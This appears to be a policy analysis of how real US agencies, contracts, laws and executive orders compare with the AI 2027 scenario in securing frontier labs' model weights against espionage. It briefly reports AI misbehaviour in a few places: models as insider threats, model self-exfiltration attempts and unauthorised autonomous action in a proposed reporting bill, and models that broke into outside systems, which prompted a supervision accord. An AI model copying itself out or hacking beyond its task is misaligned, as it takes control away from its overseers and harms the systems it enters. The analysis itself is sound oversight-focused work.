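A lab can buy radio shielding, encryption devices and guards, but not current intelligence about the foreign services trying to steal from it. In *AI 2027*, military and intelligence officers who join OpenBrain's security team bring that knowledge. Real labs have relied on briefings, public warnings and former officials.

### What the officers would bring

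Government officers might know about a particular foreign operation. According to *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage* (Constantin, 2026), Anthropic wrote in the filing for its stock-market listing that people with false identities had applied for jobs there and that it expected more to do so. An intelligence agency might already know that such an applicant's previous employer is a front, or have intercepted messages from the foreign officer who sent the applicant.

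If a lab hires a spy, it can monitor their work account and dismiss them. The FBI can arrest the spy and, with a warrant, search their home or record their calls. Each use of these powers needs a legal basis, and working inside the lab gives an agent no extra powers. Military officers generally cannot do police work inside the United States. Having agents on site would mainly let an investigation start sooner. It could also cause friction, because investigators may want to leave a spy in place to learn who is directing them, while the lab wants the spy to lose access to the model weights immediately.

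An agency could also run penetration tests, attacking the lab's systems to find weak points before a foreign service does. Few private firms can imitate an SL5 attacker. Mitch and colleagues describe two ways to use government testers. Under voluntary collaboration, labs would get more access to the tests as a service. Under a mandatory regime, the tests would help determine whether a lab met the required standard, and the regulator could suspend its operations if it fell short. That risk would give a lab some reason to hide its weakest systems, which it would have good reason to show testers under voluntary collaboration. The agency may also withhold its best tools, since using them on a company's network risks exposing them.

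The NSA's reported work with the labs mostly concerns models. *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) describes the NSA as the only federal agency with the skills and staff to test top models by attacking them. This testing shows what a model can do, but not whether someone could steal it.

### The channels that exist

Labs and agencies have exchanged information in several ways since 2025. In most of them the lab decides how far to take part.

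| Channel | Who starts it | What passes, and in which direction | Classified? | Can the lab refuse? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public warnings and guidance | Agencies | Methods of attack and suggested defences, to everyone | No | Yes, it can ignore the advice |
| Contact with the FBI | Either side | Evidence to the FBI, warnings to the lab | Sometimes | It can usually keep a breach to itself, but it must obey a warrant |
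| Briefings to House committee staff, April 2026 | Probably the committee | News about models, from the labs to Congress | Yes | Yes, unless the committee issues a subpoena |
| Frontier Model Forum, announced April 2026 | Labs | Signs of Chinese espionage, from lab to lab | No | Yes |
| Reports of cryptographic weaknesses, 2026 | Labs | Findings to the government, requests back to the labs | Details are secret, but their formal status is not public | No public order required the reports |
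| Hiring former officials | Labs | Experience and contacts, to the lab | They may not pass on classified information | Yes |

Public warnings reach every lab. The NSA set up an AI Security Center in 2023 to develop and publish advice on protecting AI systems, and the agency joined the FBI and CISA in the September 2026 advisory on distillation. Steptoe's *FBI warns of evolving tactics in trade secret theft and economic espionage* reports that the FBI has also warned American companies in general that foreign intelligence officers now do much of their recruiting online. Attackers can also read these warnings, and China rejected the distillation advisory the day after it came out (Associated Press, 2026). Agencies therefore have to leave out anything that would reveal how they got their information, and those details are often what would help a lab identify a particular spy.

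Classified briefings avoid that problem, but the best-documented ones went from the labs to the government. In April 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each briefed House committee staff on their latest models and what the models meant for the security of critical infrastructure, according to Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic meet with House committee over advanced cyber models* (2026). The Cipher Brief's *Helping the AI Industry Secure Unreleased Models is a National Security Priority*, a 2025 opinion piece, argued for regular briefings from the government to the labs, modelled on those that operators of critical infrastructure already get.

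Some labs probably receive classified warnings, which neither the labs nor the government would normally announce. But former officials told the House Intelligence Committee in July 2026 that agencies had not kept pace with China's efforts to steal technology. DiMolfetta (2026) noted in *Spies are targeting US AI labs, experts warn Congress* that AI had no dedicated counterintelligence framework like the one for quantum technology, although agencies had instructions to help protect AI.

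The Cipher Brief also called for an AI information-sharing centre, where companies could exchange warnings in confidence, and the AI Action Plan took up the idea in July 2025. In April 2026 OpenAI, Anthropic and Google's parent company, Alphabet, announced their own arrangement to share information about Chinese industrial espionage through the Frontier Model Forum, a nonprofit they had founded with Microsoft, according to FDD's *The American AI Sector Bands Together To Stop Chinese Theft* (2026). This should help against distillation, because a lab that blocks a network of fake accounts can warn the others, but the Forum cannot supply intercepted messages or the names of foreign officers.

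### Why sharing is difficult

Only cleared people can receive a classified warning, and they cannot freely explain it to uncleared colleagues. A security chief who learns that a supplier is working for Chinese intelligence may have to tell uncleared engineers to stop using it without saying why. Declassifying the warning would solve the problem, but the agency must first decide that this will not endanger its source.

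Labs have their own reasons to keep quiet about a breach, since reporting it creates a record that customers and shareholders could use against them in court. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 protects companies from some lawsuits when they share technical signs of an attack. Congress let the act lapse at the end of September 2025 and has since renewed it for only months at a time, which makes it a poor basis for a permanent arrangement. The act would also do little to protect a lab that shares a suspicion about an employee.

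A lab may also fear reporting to CAISI because it is part of the Commerce Department, which controls exports. In April 2026, senators wrote to nine companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, to ask whether they had policies for telling the government about security threats, according to Senator Banks's office (2026). The question was fair because OpenAI had not told the FBI about its 2023 forum breach.

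The Cipher Brief proposed naming AI a critical infrastructure sector, which would give the labs a lead agency to deal with. Industry groups were still lobbying for this designation in November 2026. Boguslaw (2026), in *AI Seeks Government-Sanctioned Spying on Dissenters*, objected that it would help companies and federal law enforcement exchange information about American citizens at a time of growing opposition to AI labs and data centres. The two sides could easily use a channel built to catch spies to share reports about protesters too, unless its rules limited what each may send.

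Mitch and colleagues rate voluntary collaboration "low" for the security it achieves, because it helps only in selected areas and only at firms that choose to take part. They rate mandatory standards "high". These ratings are judgements rather than measurements, but the concern about voluntary participation is sound, because a lab that neglects security is also likely to skip the briefings.

### Former officials on the payroll

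The labs have also hired former intelligence agency staff. Anthropic recruited nine employees for counterintelligence work in 2024, 14 in 2025 and 33 in 2026 up to mid-November, according to *The hottest job in AI right now may be counterintelligence* (Ma, 2026). Companies were paying former intelligence officers as much as $500,000.

OpenAI has hired from the CIA, and in August 2025 it made Aristedes Mahairas, who had spent nearly 24 years at the FBI, its global head of corporate security. Its board includes Paul Nakasone, who led the NSA when it announced its AI Security Center. Anthropic has also hired from the intelligence agencies, and some of those recruits watch its own staff for risks. The company has a national security advisory council whose members include David Cohen, twice deputy director of the CIA. Constantin links this hiring to a series of espionage cases, including a listening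 device in an OpenAI meeting room.

These former officials know how foreign intelligence services work and whom to call in Washington. They generally lose access to new intelligence when they leave government, so their knowledge of current operations goes out of date. They also answer to the company, whereas the officers in *AI 2027* answer to the White House. If a chief executive decides that a security measure would slow research too much, a former FBI agent employed by the lab can argue or resign. But a lab can speak openly to its own employee without worrying about what will reach a regulator.

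### The cryptography request

In July 2026 Anthropic published two cryptographic attacks that its researchers had found with Claude Mythos Preview. One significantly weakened HAWK, a digital signature scheme designed to resist quantum computers, and the other worked against a reduced version of AES, the most widely used cipher of its type. Neither affected systems in use, according to Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses*. Anthropic and its rivals handled later findings much more secretively.

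Private talks with the government had begun by the summer. VandeHei reported that Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google told the NSA and CAISI that they were progressing far faster than expected on mathematics that could help break encryption. They had not broken encryption but believed they plausibly could with enough computing power. Intelligence officials feared, among other things, that China might steal the work.

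The NSA then asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause the cryptography research and leave any further work to a small team coordinating closely with the agency. Faisal (2026), in *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports*, attributes this account to the New York Times, which cited people familiar with the matter. A pause is an unusual defence against theft, but a lab that stops the research has fewer new secrets to guard.

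The public learned of the discoveries on 2 December, when the NSA announced that AI companies had disclosed findings affecting some cryptographic systems in current use (PBS News, *Tech companies back U.S. call to upgrade encryption systems*, 2026). The agency urged an immediate move to post-quantum encryption, which rests on different mathematics. Officials said the same day that there was no "immediate and widespread threat", but cryptocurrencies plunged (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, *The world is not ending*, 2026).

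In a joint statement published by Anthropic (2026) on 5 December, the two labs said they had separately found the weaknesses while testing unreleased models, had promptly told the government, and had consulted it closely on what to disclose and when. They also said they had restricted access to the findings, had tightened security around their most capable models, and were withholding their methods. They announced no pause, and cited the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser's argument that slowing legitimate research would not stop adversaries from making similar discoveries.

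The pause probably still happened. Two anonymous sources told Reuters that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had stopped the work at the NSA's request, according to Geo News' *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026). Google's work had nearly stopped in November, and one source said Anthropic's had been on hold since October. VandeHei was less sure that every lab had complied. The joint statement doesn't contradict either account, because a company can restrict access to old findings and also stop looking for new ones.

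If these reports are right, three competing companies halted research when asked to, though no public law or order required it. At least two of them had publicly endorsed an argument against slowing such work, so they probably did not stop only because they agreed with the NSA. But OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said on a podcast broadcast on 6 December that the government was right to decide how such work is done and who sees it.

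The Commerce Department's June order to Anthropic also gave the labs reason to worry about refusing. VandeHei reported that the NSA examines unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knows and occasionally slows their release, and that the administration has rejected or pulled back several models. A lab that turned down the NSA in October might need the agency's goodwill to release a model in January.

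Accepting the request meant giving up little, however, because few customers pay a lab to look for flaws in encryption, and if all three labs stop, none falls behind the others. Moving researchers into shielded buildings or taking a model offline would be a much larger sacrifice. The case is therefore good evidence that labs will comply with a narrow request about a frightening capability, but only weak evidence that they would accept SL5 on the same terms.

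The NSA may soon go beyond requests. By 7 December it had shown the companies proposed rules that would require security clearances for sensitive cryptography work, limit what commercial users can do, and let the agency see significant findings first. Reuters could not establish whether the rules would be formal requirements or who would enforce them. Clearances would bring back the problem of foreign staff, and one source said some non-American cryptographers could lose access to their own work.

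Christopher Soghoian, an independent security expert, told Reuters that the effort would fail because foreign companies would do the research anyway. One of the sources said the pause at Anthropic was nearly two months long and cited estimates that Chinese models were only 90 days behind. If Chinese developers kept working on cryptography during the pause, it would have cut a 90-day lead in that field by about two-thirds. Secrecy can still give organisations time to change their encryption if they act quickly. Anthropic and OpenAI plan to move their systems to post-quantum encryption by mid-2027, but many organisations will take longer.

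### No public evidence of officials stationed in a lab

As of early December 2026, there is no public evidence that government security personnel are stationed inside a frontier lab. The former officials work for the companies. The reports describe the small cryptography team as coordinating with the NSA but do not say that government officers would sit on it.

OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX agreed to hire external safety auditors by 31 December, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026). This follows a voluntary AI safety accord that the White House published on 29 September, described in *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026). The companies choose and pay the auditors, who would monitor model safety but have no authority to look for spies.

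The lack of public evidence proves less because some of the government's work with the labs is secret. The cryptography talks stayed private for months, and *As AI models break free, White House works with firms* (Tucker, 2026) reports that in August the White House was already working with companies on other undisclosed safety measures. But several news organisations eventually reported on the cryptography talks within the same week, even though the talks probably involved few people at each company. Hundreds of employees would have seen dozens of officers working in a lab's offices for a year, and some of those employees talk to reporters. The public record is therefore fairly strong evidence against a large, long-standing deployment like the one in *AI 2027*. It is much weaker evidence against a few liaison officers or a posting that began in the autumn.

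## Security rules that come with selling to the government

In *AI 2027*, the White House first gains leverage over OpenBrain's security by adding terms to a defence contract. Real labs' sales to the government also come with security rules. By late 2026, the rules in force mostly protected the government's data in the places where agencies used a model, and did much less to protect the lab's own copy of the weights.

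### How FedRAMP works

FedRAMP authorises cloud services rather than companies or models. Its traditional process has five steps:

1. The provider works out how much harm a breach of the agency's data would cause. Limited harm means a Low impact level, serious harm means Moderate, and severe or catastrophic harm means High.
2. The provider puts the matching set of security controls in place: 156 for Low, 323 for Moderate and 410 for High. They come from a NIST catalogue and cover matters such as logins, encryption, record-keeping and staff screening.
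3. An independent assessor tests the controls.
4. An agency official reads the results and decides whether to accept the remaining risk. Other agencies can reuse the evidence, but each makes its own decision.
5. The provider keeps scanning for weaknesses and reporting to its customers, and an assessor returns every year.

FedRAMP authorization often took more than a year. In March 2025 the General Services Administration, which runs FedRAMP, announced a faster version called 20x. It replaces much of the paperwork with automated evidence that security settings are working.

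From 18 August 2025, FedRAMP (2025) gave priority to chatbots for federal workers. To qualify, a service needed demand from at least five major agencies or a recommendation from the government's council of chief information officers. It also had to offer business features such as single sign-on, keep customers' data separate, and be able to meet the 20x requirements within two months.

Under one of the criteria, a provider that trains a model on an agency's data must guarantee that the resulting model information stays in the agency's environment unless the agency agrees otherwise. This protects confidential files, which a model trained on them may reveal, but it doesn't cover the general-purpose model that the lab had already built.

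ChatGPT Enterprise was the first service on the priority list. The pilot for Moderate authorisations ran from November 2025 to the end of March 2026 and drew 14 qualifying submissions, according to FedRAMP (2026). On 27 April, OpenAI (2026) announced that ChatGPT Enterprise and its API, which lets other software use its models, had reached Moderate. Agencies could then use OpenAI's most powerful models, including GPT-5.5, about eight months after the fast route opened. Moderate is one level below FedRAMP High, the standard in RAND's SL4 benchmark.

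### Approval belongs to the host

The Pentagon has its own security scale for cloud services, which builds on FedRAMP. Impact Level 2 (IL2) covers public and other low-sensitivity information. IL4 covers controlled unclassified information, such as technical data under export controls, and IL5 covers more sensitive information of that kind. IL6 covers classified information up to Secret. Top Secret systems follow separate rules.

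Most frontier models entered government through large cloud and software companies. These are some of the main approvals that the companies and the Pentagon have announced:

| Model and host | Level | Announced |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI models on Microsoft's government cloud | FedRAMP High | August 2024 |
| Claude on Palantir's defence platform, running on Amazon's cloud | IL6 | November 2024 |
| OpenAI models on Microsoft's Secret cloud | IL6 | April 2025 |
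| Claude on Amazon's government cloud | FedRAMP High, IL4 and IL5 | June 2025 |
| Google's Gemini on GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's AI platform | IL5 | December 2025 |
| ChatGPT Enterprise and API, run by OpenAI | FedRAMP Moderate | April 2026 |

In December 2025 the Pentagon also said that it would add xAI's Grok to GenAI.mil at IL5.

Agencies could use OpenAI's models on Microsoft's servers at FedRAMP High 20 months before OpenAI's own service reached the lower Moderate level. The earlier approval was for servers that Microsoft ran. It showed that Microsoft's government cloud could protect an agency's data, but agencies could learn almost nothing from it about security in OpenAI's offices or training clusters.

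Classified deployments go further, because the host puts a copy of the model on a network with no internet connection. Bloomberg reported in May 2024 that Microsoft had done this with GPT-4 for US intelligence agencies. That copy should be much harder to steal remotely than one in a commercial data centre.

Even so, a classified cloud may not meet SL5. Thiergart and colleagues treat IL6 and FedRAMP High as starting points. They expect SL5 to require most of the controls in existing high-security standards plus their own additions, such as the hardware cap on outgoing data. As of March 2026, they had not published a detailed comparison of IL6 and SL5.

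A classified network does not remove the risk that an AI model itself poses. Apollo Research's *Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk* argues that agencies and contractors should treat models with access to these networks as possible insider threats.

### Following one model from training to classified use

If a lab trains a model in its own data centre, sells it to the public and also supplies it to civilian agencies and the military, it has copies of the model in several places, under different rules.

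| Place | What a thief could find there | FedRAMP or Impact Level |
|---|---|---|
| Research office | Unpublished methods and plans for the next model | None |
| Training cluster | Master copy of the weights, unreleased models, training code | None |
| Commercial cloud | Copies that serve the public | None |
| Service for civilian agencies | A copy of the weights and the agencies' data | FedRAMP, at the authorised level |
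| Cloud for unclassified military work | A copy of the weights and military data | Usually IL4 or IL5 |
| Classified cloud | A copy of the weights and classified data | IL6, or the separate rules for Top Secret |

Unless the lab has retrained the model for the government, its training cluster and the classified cloud hold the same weights, and a thief needs only one copy. Strong protection for the classified copy therefore does little to prevent theft of the weights if the lab guards the copy in its training cluster badly.

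Suppose, for illustration, that the yearly chance of theft is 10% at the training cluster, 10% at the commercial cloud and 1% at the classified cloud, and that the three risks are independent. The chance that a thief gets the weights from at least one of them is 1 − (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.99), or 19.8%. Making the classified cloud perfectly secure would reduce this only to 19%, while halving the risk at the training cluster would reduce it to about 15%.

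These places are not completely separate. A FedRAMP assessment covers systems that handle an agency's data or could affect its security, so an assessor might examine how the lab delivers new versions of a model. A lab that runs its own government service may also use the same login system and security team for its research. Securing these to meet FedRAMP's requirements would also help protect the weights. This benefit is probably smaller for a lab that sells through Amazon or Microsoft, because the cloud company does much of the FedRAMP work.

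In *AI 2027*, thieves steal the unreleased Agent-2 from OpenBrain's own servers. FedRAMP and the Impact Levels don't cover those servers, so they would not have prevented the theft.

### A defence law that could reach the master copy

Congress has told the Defense Department to write contract rules that could cover much more. The National Defense Authorization Act for fiscal year 2026, the annual defence policy law, became law on 18 December 2025. Section 1513 orders the department to develop a framework for the cyber and physical security of the AI systems it acquires, and then to require its contractors to follow that framework.

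What contractors must protect includes model weights, source code, training data, and details of the methods and algorithms used to develop the system, according to the text of *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1513* (2025) in AGORA, a database of AI laws. The framework has to address theft, tampering and compromised supply chains. Its strictest requirements, for the models most attractive to the most capable attackers, should give protection similar to that of national security systems. The government uses those systems for intelligence, military command and classified work.

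If the Pentagon applied this language fully, it would cover the training cluster. A lab that supplied a model to the military would have to guard the master copy of the weights, because the system the military bought uses those same weights. Protecting the methods would also help protect unreleased models, since a lab usually builds its next model with many of the same techniques.

But other parts of the section could produce much weaker rules:

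- It covers systems that the Pentagon has acquired. The weights of an unreleased model fall outside it unless the Pentagon is already paying for that model, and a lab might argue that selling access to a chatbot does not make the underlying model an acquired system.
- The Pentagon must tailor the requirements narrowly, as far as practicable, to the particular technology and to what each contractor does with it.
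- It must weigh the benefits of extra security against the cost of slowing AI development.
- The item on insider threats refers to the Defense Department's workforce. The framework could still cover a lab's researchers, because the list of topics isn't exhaustive, but Congress did not name them.

The omission of vetting for lab staff matters because in *AI 2027* the thieves get in through an OpenBrain insider. Strong network rules alone would leave that route open.

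Crowell & Moring's *CMMC for AI?* (2026) explains that the Pentagon would add the requirements to its procurement regulations and to its Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification, which checks that contractors protect sensitive defence information. A contractor that broke the requirements could lose its contract, and one that lied about complying could face a fraud claim. The requirements would still be contract conditions rather than a security mandate.

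Section 1513 sets no deadline for the framework, but it required a status update to Congress within 180 days, by 16 June 2026. The Pentagon does not appear to have published the framework or a matching contract rule by early December. Section 1512, which covers how the department secures the AI it uses, required a report by 31 August. The department had not yet delivered it in mid-August, according to the Washington Examiner's *The Pentagon is cutting red tape*.

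### Proposals for fiscal year 2027

In June 2026, Senator Kirsten Gillibrand introduced a bill that would deal with a different weakness, which is that labs can keep thefts to themselves. Her *Secure and Accountable Military AI Act of 2026* would put a reporting clause in the Pentagon's contracts with frontier AI developers, including existing contracts. A lab would have to report within 72 hours of discovering:

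- the theft of model weights, or a credible attempt to steal them, including an attempt by a model to copy itself out
- an attempt by a foreign adversary to obtain sensitive information about a model, for example through a member of staff
- a serious compromise of its supply chain
- tampering with its training data, safety filters or monitoring.

The lab would have seven days to report serious weaknesses and worrying behaviour by its models, such as unauthorised autonomous action. The Pentagon would pass these reports to the NSA's AI Security Center, among others, and notify Congress.

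This clause is broader than section 1513 in one respect. It covers incidents involving any model the contractor has developed or trained, and does not say the Pentagon must have bought it. A lab would therefore have to report the theft of an unreleased model like Agent-2, but the bill sets no standard for preventing such a theft.

The definitions might not clearly cover an incident like the 2023 breach of OpenAI's internal forum. The hacker took no weights and, OpenAI believed, had no ties to a foreign government, so the clauses on stolen weights and foreign adversaries might not have applied. A lab in the same position might have to disclose a failure of its access controls, but it could argue that the failure was not serious enough to require a report.

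Gillibrand's bill went to the Armed Services Committee, which reported its own defence bill for fiscal year 2027 on 15 June. Bill Sponsor's *Senate Bill 4784* (2026) lists a section of the committee's bill headed "Insider threat reporting and voluntary guidance for large artificial intelligence contractors". The heading suggests that contractors would have to report insider threats but could choose whether to follow the security advice. Another section concerns prototypes of secure AI data centres.

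The House subcommittee responsible for cyber policy concentrated on the Pentagon's own use of AI. Its text in the House Armed Services Committee's *H.R. 8800—National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* would create a programme for reporting AI incidents within the department and a framework for getting new models onto its platforms quickly. Fast adoption could conflict with strict security rules for suppliers, since every additional check delays a model.

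One House amendment came much closer to the scenarios. The text, published by the House Rules Committee (2026) in June, called for an assessment of whether the Pentagon should lead a centralised, highly secure project to develop AGI, covering the project's location, staffing and defences against Chinese espionage. It also called for strategies to protect the weights of advanced models and the core insights behind them. The project resembles the one Aschenbrenner proposed, but the amendment did not authorise anyone to start it.

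None of these provisions appears to have become law by early December 2026. A motion to begin debating the Senate's bill failed 50 to 46 on 14 July because it needed 60 votes (LegiScan, *US SB4784*, 2026). By mid-October the full House had passed its version, but the Senate's had not moved past the committee stage, according to *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* (Cooper and Burke, 2026). A Senate spending summary from November still referred to the act by the committee bill's number.

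### Could a contract do what it does in *AI 2027*?

Without waiting for section 1513, the Pentagon can negotiate stricter terms in a single contract, as it does with the fictional OpenBrain. It could ask a lab to get security clearances for its staff, let government testers attack its systems, and give officials an office in the building. The Defense Contract Management Agency already keeps staff at some large weapons plants, but they check quality, cost and delivery and do not look for spies.

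A government contract can impose security rules only if the lab agrees to them. In July 2025 the Pentagon announced AI contracts worth up to $200 million each, according to Mondaq's *AI Implications in Senate and House Committees' Versions of FY 2026 NDAA*. That is about 0.6% of the $35 billion that OpenBrain earns in the scenario's 2026, and far too little to pay for SL5, since IFP's proposal put the cost of full-scale secure data centres in the tens of billions. A lab that considered only the revenue would turn down such a contract if it required SL5. Mitch and colleagues see the same limit in any scheme based on federal purchasing, because developers may choose not to take part if the requirements are too strict.

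The government has stronger leverage when it threatens to exclude a company from government business. LawAI notes that Congress has used the annual defence act to bar the government from using certain foreign suppliers, including Huawei in the act for 2019 and DeepSeek in the act for 2026. The Pentagon used a different power against an American lab when it designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, which can exclude a company's products from defence work.

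The dispute was about how the military could use Claude, not about weak protection of weights. Anthropic had sought assurances that the military would not use Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans, and the government refused to accept any restrictions, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (2026). On 25 September 2026, a federal appeals court upheld the designation by two votes to one. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case.

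The appeals court's majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was itself a security risk, as the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer explained in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026). In August a federal court in California had ruled that a parallel designation under a different law was unconstitutional retaliation for the company's speech. The appeals court's ruling still stood in mid-November.

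The Anthropic case is good evidence that the Pentagon will put heavy pressure on a leading lab through procurement, but weaker evidence that such pressure would make labs more secure. Anthropic refused to yield on how the military could use its model, and a lab might more readily accept security terms that it already partly wanted. But once the Pentagon excludes a company, it also loses the contract through which it could have required better protection for the model's weights.

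## The AI Action Plan, Executive Order 14409 and testing before release

Procurement rules apply only to labs that want government business. For the labs as a group, the Trump administration has relied since July 2025 on a policy plan, an executive order and voluntary testing. Most of this work concerns what a model can do, such as whether it can break into a network, rather than who could steal its weights, so a lab can cooperate with every test and still have poor weight security.

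### What the Action Plan asked for

The White House's *America's AI Action Plan* (2025) recommends actions to federal agencies. Four of them bear on lab security:

| Recommended action | Agencies in charge | Closest known step by late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| "Collaborate" with leading developers so that they can protect their AI from hackers, insiders and other threats | Defense, Homeland Security, CAISI, intelligence agencies | Presidential memorandum in June 2026; advisory on distillation in September |
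| "Establish" an AI information-sharing centre | Homeland Security, with CAISI and the National Cyber Director's office | A separate clearinghouse for software flaws, ordered in June 2026 |
| "Create" technical standards for high-security AI data centres | Defense, intelligence agencies, National Security Council, NIST | The same June memorandum, which covers data-centre security |
| "Evaluate" frontier models for national security risks | CAISI | More than 40 evaluations by May 2026 |

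Only the evaluations were clearly in place by late 2026. It is unclear whether Homeland Security had opened the information-sharing centre by then, or whether the agencies had finished the data-centre standards. Neither would necessarily do much to protect a lab's own servers. The centre is meant for critical infrastructure, a category that AI companies were still lobbying to join in November, and the standards are for data centres that serve the military and intelligence agencies.

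The first item comes closest to the scenarios because it mentions insider threats. But it has agencies help companies protect themselves and gives no agency power over a company that declines the help.

National Security Presidential Memorandum 11, which Trump signed on 5 June 2026, also directs the defence and energy secretaries, the Director of National Intelligence and the head of the NSA to work with industry on securing data centres and advanced AI. This could include shared intelligence, joint testing and technical support, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Like the Action Plan nearly a year earlier, the memorandum instructs agencies to help labs but places no requirements on the labs themselves.

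### What CAISI's testers receive

CAISI has testing agreements with five developers. It announced the first two, with OpenAI and Anthropic, in August 2024 and later renegotiated them to fit the Trump administration's priorities, MeriTalk reports. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI followed on 5 May 2026.

Testers can examine a model before and after release, often with its safeguards reduced or removed. Specialists from other agencies can take part, and the agreements allow testing in classified environments, according to NIST. Classified testing should let the government try questions too sensitive to send to a company's servers.

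A version without safeguards is also the one an attacker would most want. If the testers query it on the lab's own servers, the lab has another set of accounts to protect. If the lab installs a copy in a classified facility, government staff have to protect the model file. NIST's announcement doesn't specify which arrangement is usual. It mentions voluntary product improvements but no standard that a lab must meet for protecting its weights.

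### How Executive Order 14409 works

Trump had planned to sign an order on frontier models on 21 May 2026 but called off the ceremony that day and told reporters he disliked "certain aspects" of the text. He had reportedly taken calls from David Sacks, his former AI adviser, and other tech leaders (Mitchell, *Trump Signs Scaled-Back Executive Order on Preventing AI Cyber Threats*, 2026). The draft called on developers to make their "covered frontier models" available to the government, according to Politico, as cited in SiliconANGLE's *Trump signs scaled-back version of AI executive order* (2026). The order Trump signed on 2 June was narrower and made the review explicitly voluntary.

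The text in the Federal Register sets up the following process:

1. The NSA and other agencies develop a classified benchmark of AI models' cyber abilities and set a threshold for "covered frontier models".
2. A developer can ask whether a model it is working on meets the threshold. The NSA's director decides after consulting other officials.
3. The developer can give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before it plans to release the model to "other trusted partners".
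4. The developer and the government together choose the partners who get early access, partly to help defend critical infrastructure.

The 30-day period ends when the lab releases the model to partners, which may happen well before the public release. A lab that keeps a model for its own research, as OpenBrain does with Agent-2 in *AI 2027*, has no such release date, so the process could miss the model that a foreign intelligence service would most want to steal.

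The order also states that nothing in this section authorises "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". Officials therefore cannot use the section as the legal basis for requiring a licence, but the disclaimer does not limit their powers under other laws, such as the export controls that the Commerce Department used against Anthropic ten days later. The order creates no rights that a company could enforce in court, so a lab that felt forced into the review could not sue on the basis of the disclaimer.

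The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA both sets the threshold and decides which models cross it, so nobody outside the agency is in a position to catch its errors. It proposes that federally funded research centres, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, act as independent assessors, with cleared agencies still making the final decision. These centres have secure facilities and don't depend on AI companies for money. Using them would lengthen the review, though, and give more people access to an unreleased model.

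### What the order does for weights

Executive Order 14409 does not mention model weights. Its opening section promises to protect American intellectual property from "theft by adversaries", but none of the tasks that follow requires anyone to secure a developer's own copy of a model.

The order is more specific about what the government receives. Access must come with "appropriate" protections for confidentiality, cybersecurity, insider risk and intellectual property, but the order names no standard for them. It does not expressly require officials to delete a copy after the 30 days, although the terms agreed with a developer could require this.

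The agencies filled in some of this in August, in the framework that carries out the order. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported on 4 August that models under review would stay in high-security environments, with detailed logs of who used them and limits on which employees could use them. It isn't clear whether "employees" means the government's staff, the company's or both. If the limits apply to the company's staff, they would be a rare case of federal terms restricting access inside a lab, though only for a month.

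The Congressional Research Service warns that collecting sensitive model details in federal systems could attract attackers. The added risk matters more when a lab protects its own copies well. For the lab in the earlier illustration, a government copy with a 1% yearly risk of theft would raise the total chance of theft only from 19.8% to 20.6%. For a lab that had cut its own total risk to 1%, the same copy would almost double that risk.

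The Congressional Research Service expects participating companies to face more probing questions about their models' architecture and training data. The answers could also reveal algorithmic secrets to officials, which securing the model files would not prevent.

Trusted partners also add risk, because each one is another place from which someone might reach the model. In April, an outside group had already got into Claude Mythos Preview through one of Anthropic's vendors. The order sets no public criteria for choosing partners. The Federation of American Scientists wants NIST to publish criteria, mainly so that companies can tell whether they qualify, but the criteria could also cover how well a partner guards its access.

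### A framework that companies had to memorise

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google commented on a draft of the framework, according to The Next Web. Forlini (2026) reported that the White House reviewed the resulting framework on 4 August with companies including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. The White House did not plan to publish it, and it was still unpublished on 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026).

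Even the companies at the meeting could not scan or photograph the final text, so they were largely working from memory, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026) of 9 September. Keeping the benchmark secret makes sense, since it could tell an adversary which hacking skills the NSA worries about. There seems to be much less reason to make companies rely on memory for the procedure for submitting a model.

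The framework covers closed models with state-of-the-art abilities and national security risks, but it does not clearly define either term. One of Axios' sources summed up the definition as the government telling companies that they know when they are making a new frontier model.

It does not cover open models. That makes sense for weight security, because nobody needs to steal a file that anyone can download, but it leaves a serious gap in testing, because a developer cannot recall an open model that turns out to be dangerous.

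Axios reported that officials also encouraged companies to submit models as close to public release as possible, not early versions. This lets testers see roughly what users will get. But a nearly finished model may have been on the lab's servers for months, and a thief could have taken it before anyone in government knew what it could do.

In late August, the NSA's deputy director said the agency wanted access to "all" AI models, though he did not name the companies taking part, according to *NSA wants access to 'all' AI models, top official says* (DiMolfetta, 2026).

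### The autumn accord

After models from OpenAI and Anthropic broke into outside systems, the White House turned to how labs supervise their own models. On 29 September, Trump signed an accord with six companies that sets out four layers of supervision (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Each company monitors its models' abilities and behaviour, an internal team checks that the monitoring works, an outside auditor checks it again, and an independent board committee oversees them all. The companies also agreed to stop their models from hacking into systems in unintended ways. As Mascellino describes them, none of the four layers deals with theft of weights.

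Trump called the accord "morally binding", and the White House announced no way to enforce it, according to Duball in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. According to the accord's text, it may eventually make sense to turn the measures into law. For now, the accord is self-regulation. Londono (2026) considers this in many ways a positive step in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, written for the libertarian Cato Institute.

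On 3 December the companies agreed to deadlines. Each is to have an internal safety team, an outside auditor and a published timetable for technical controls by the end of the month, and minimum internal standards for those controls by 31 January 2027. Stan points out that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. A company could include protection of its weights in its standards, but the published commitments don't require it.

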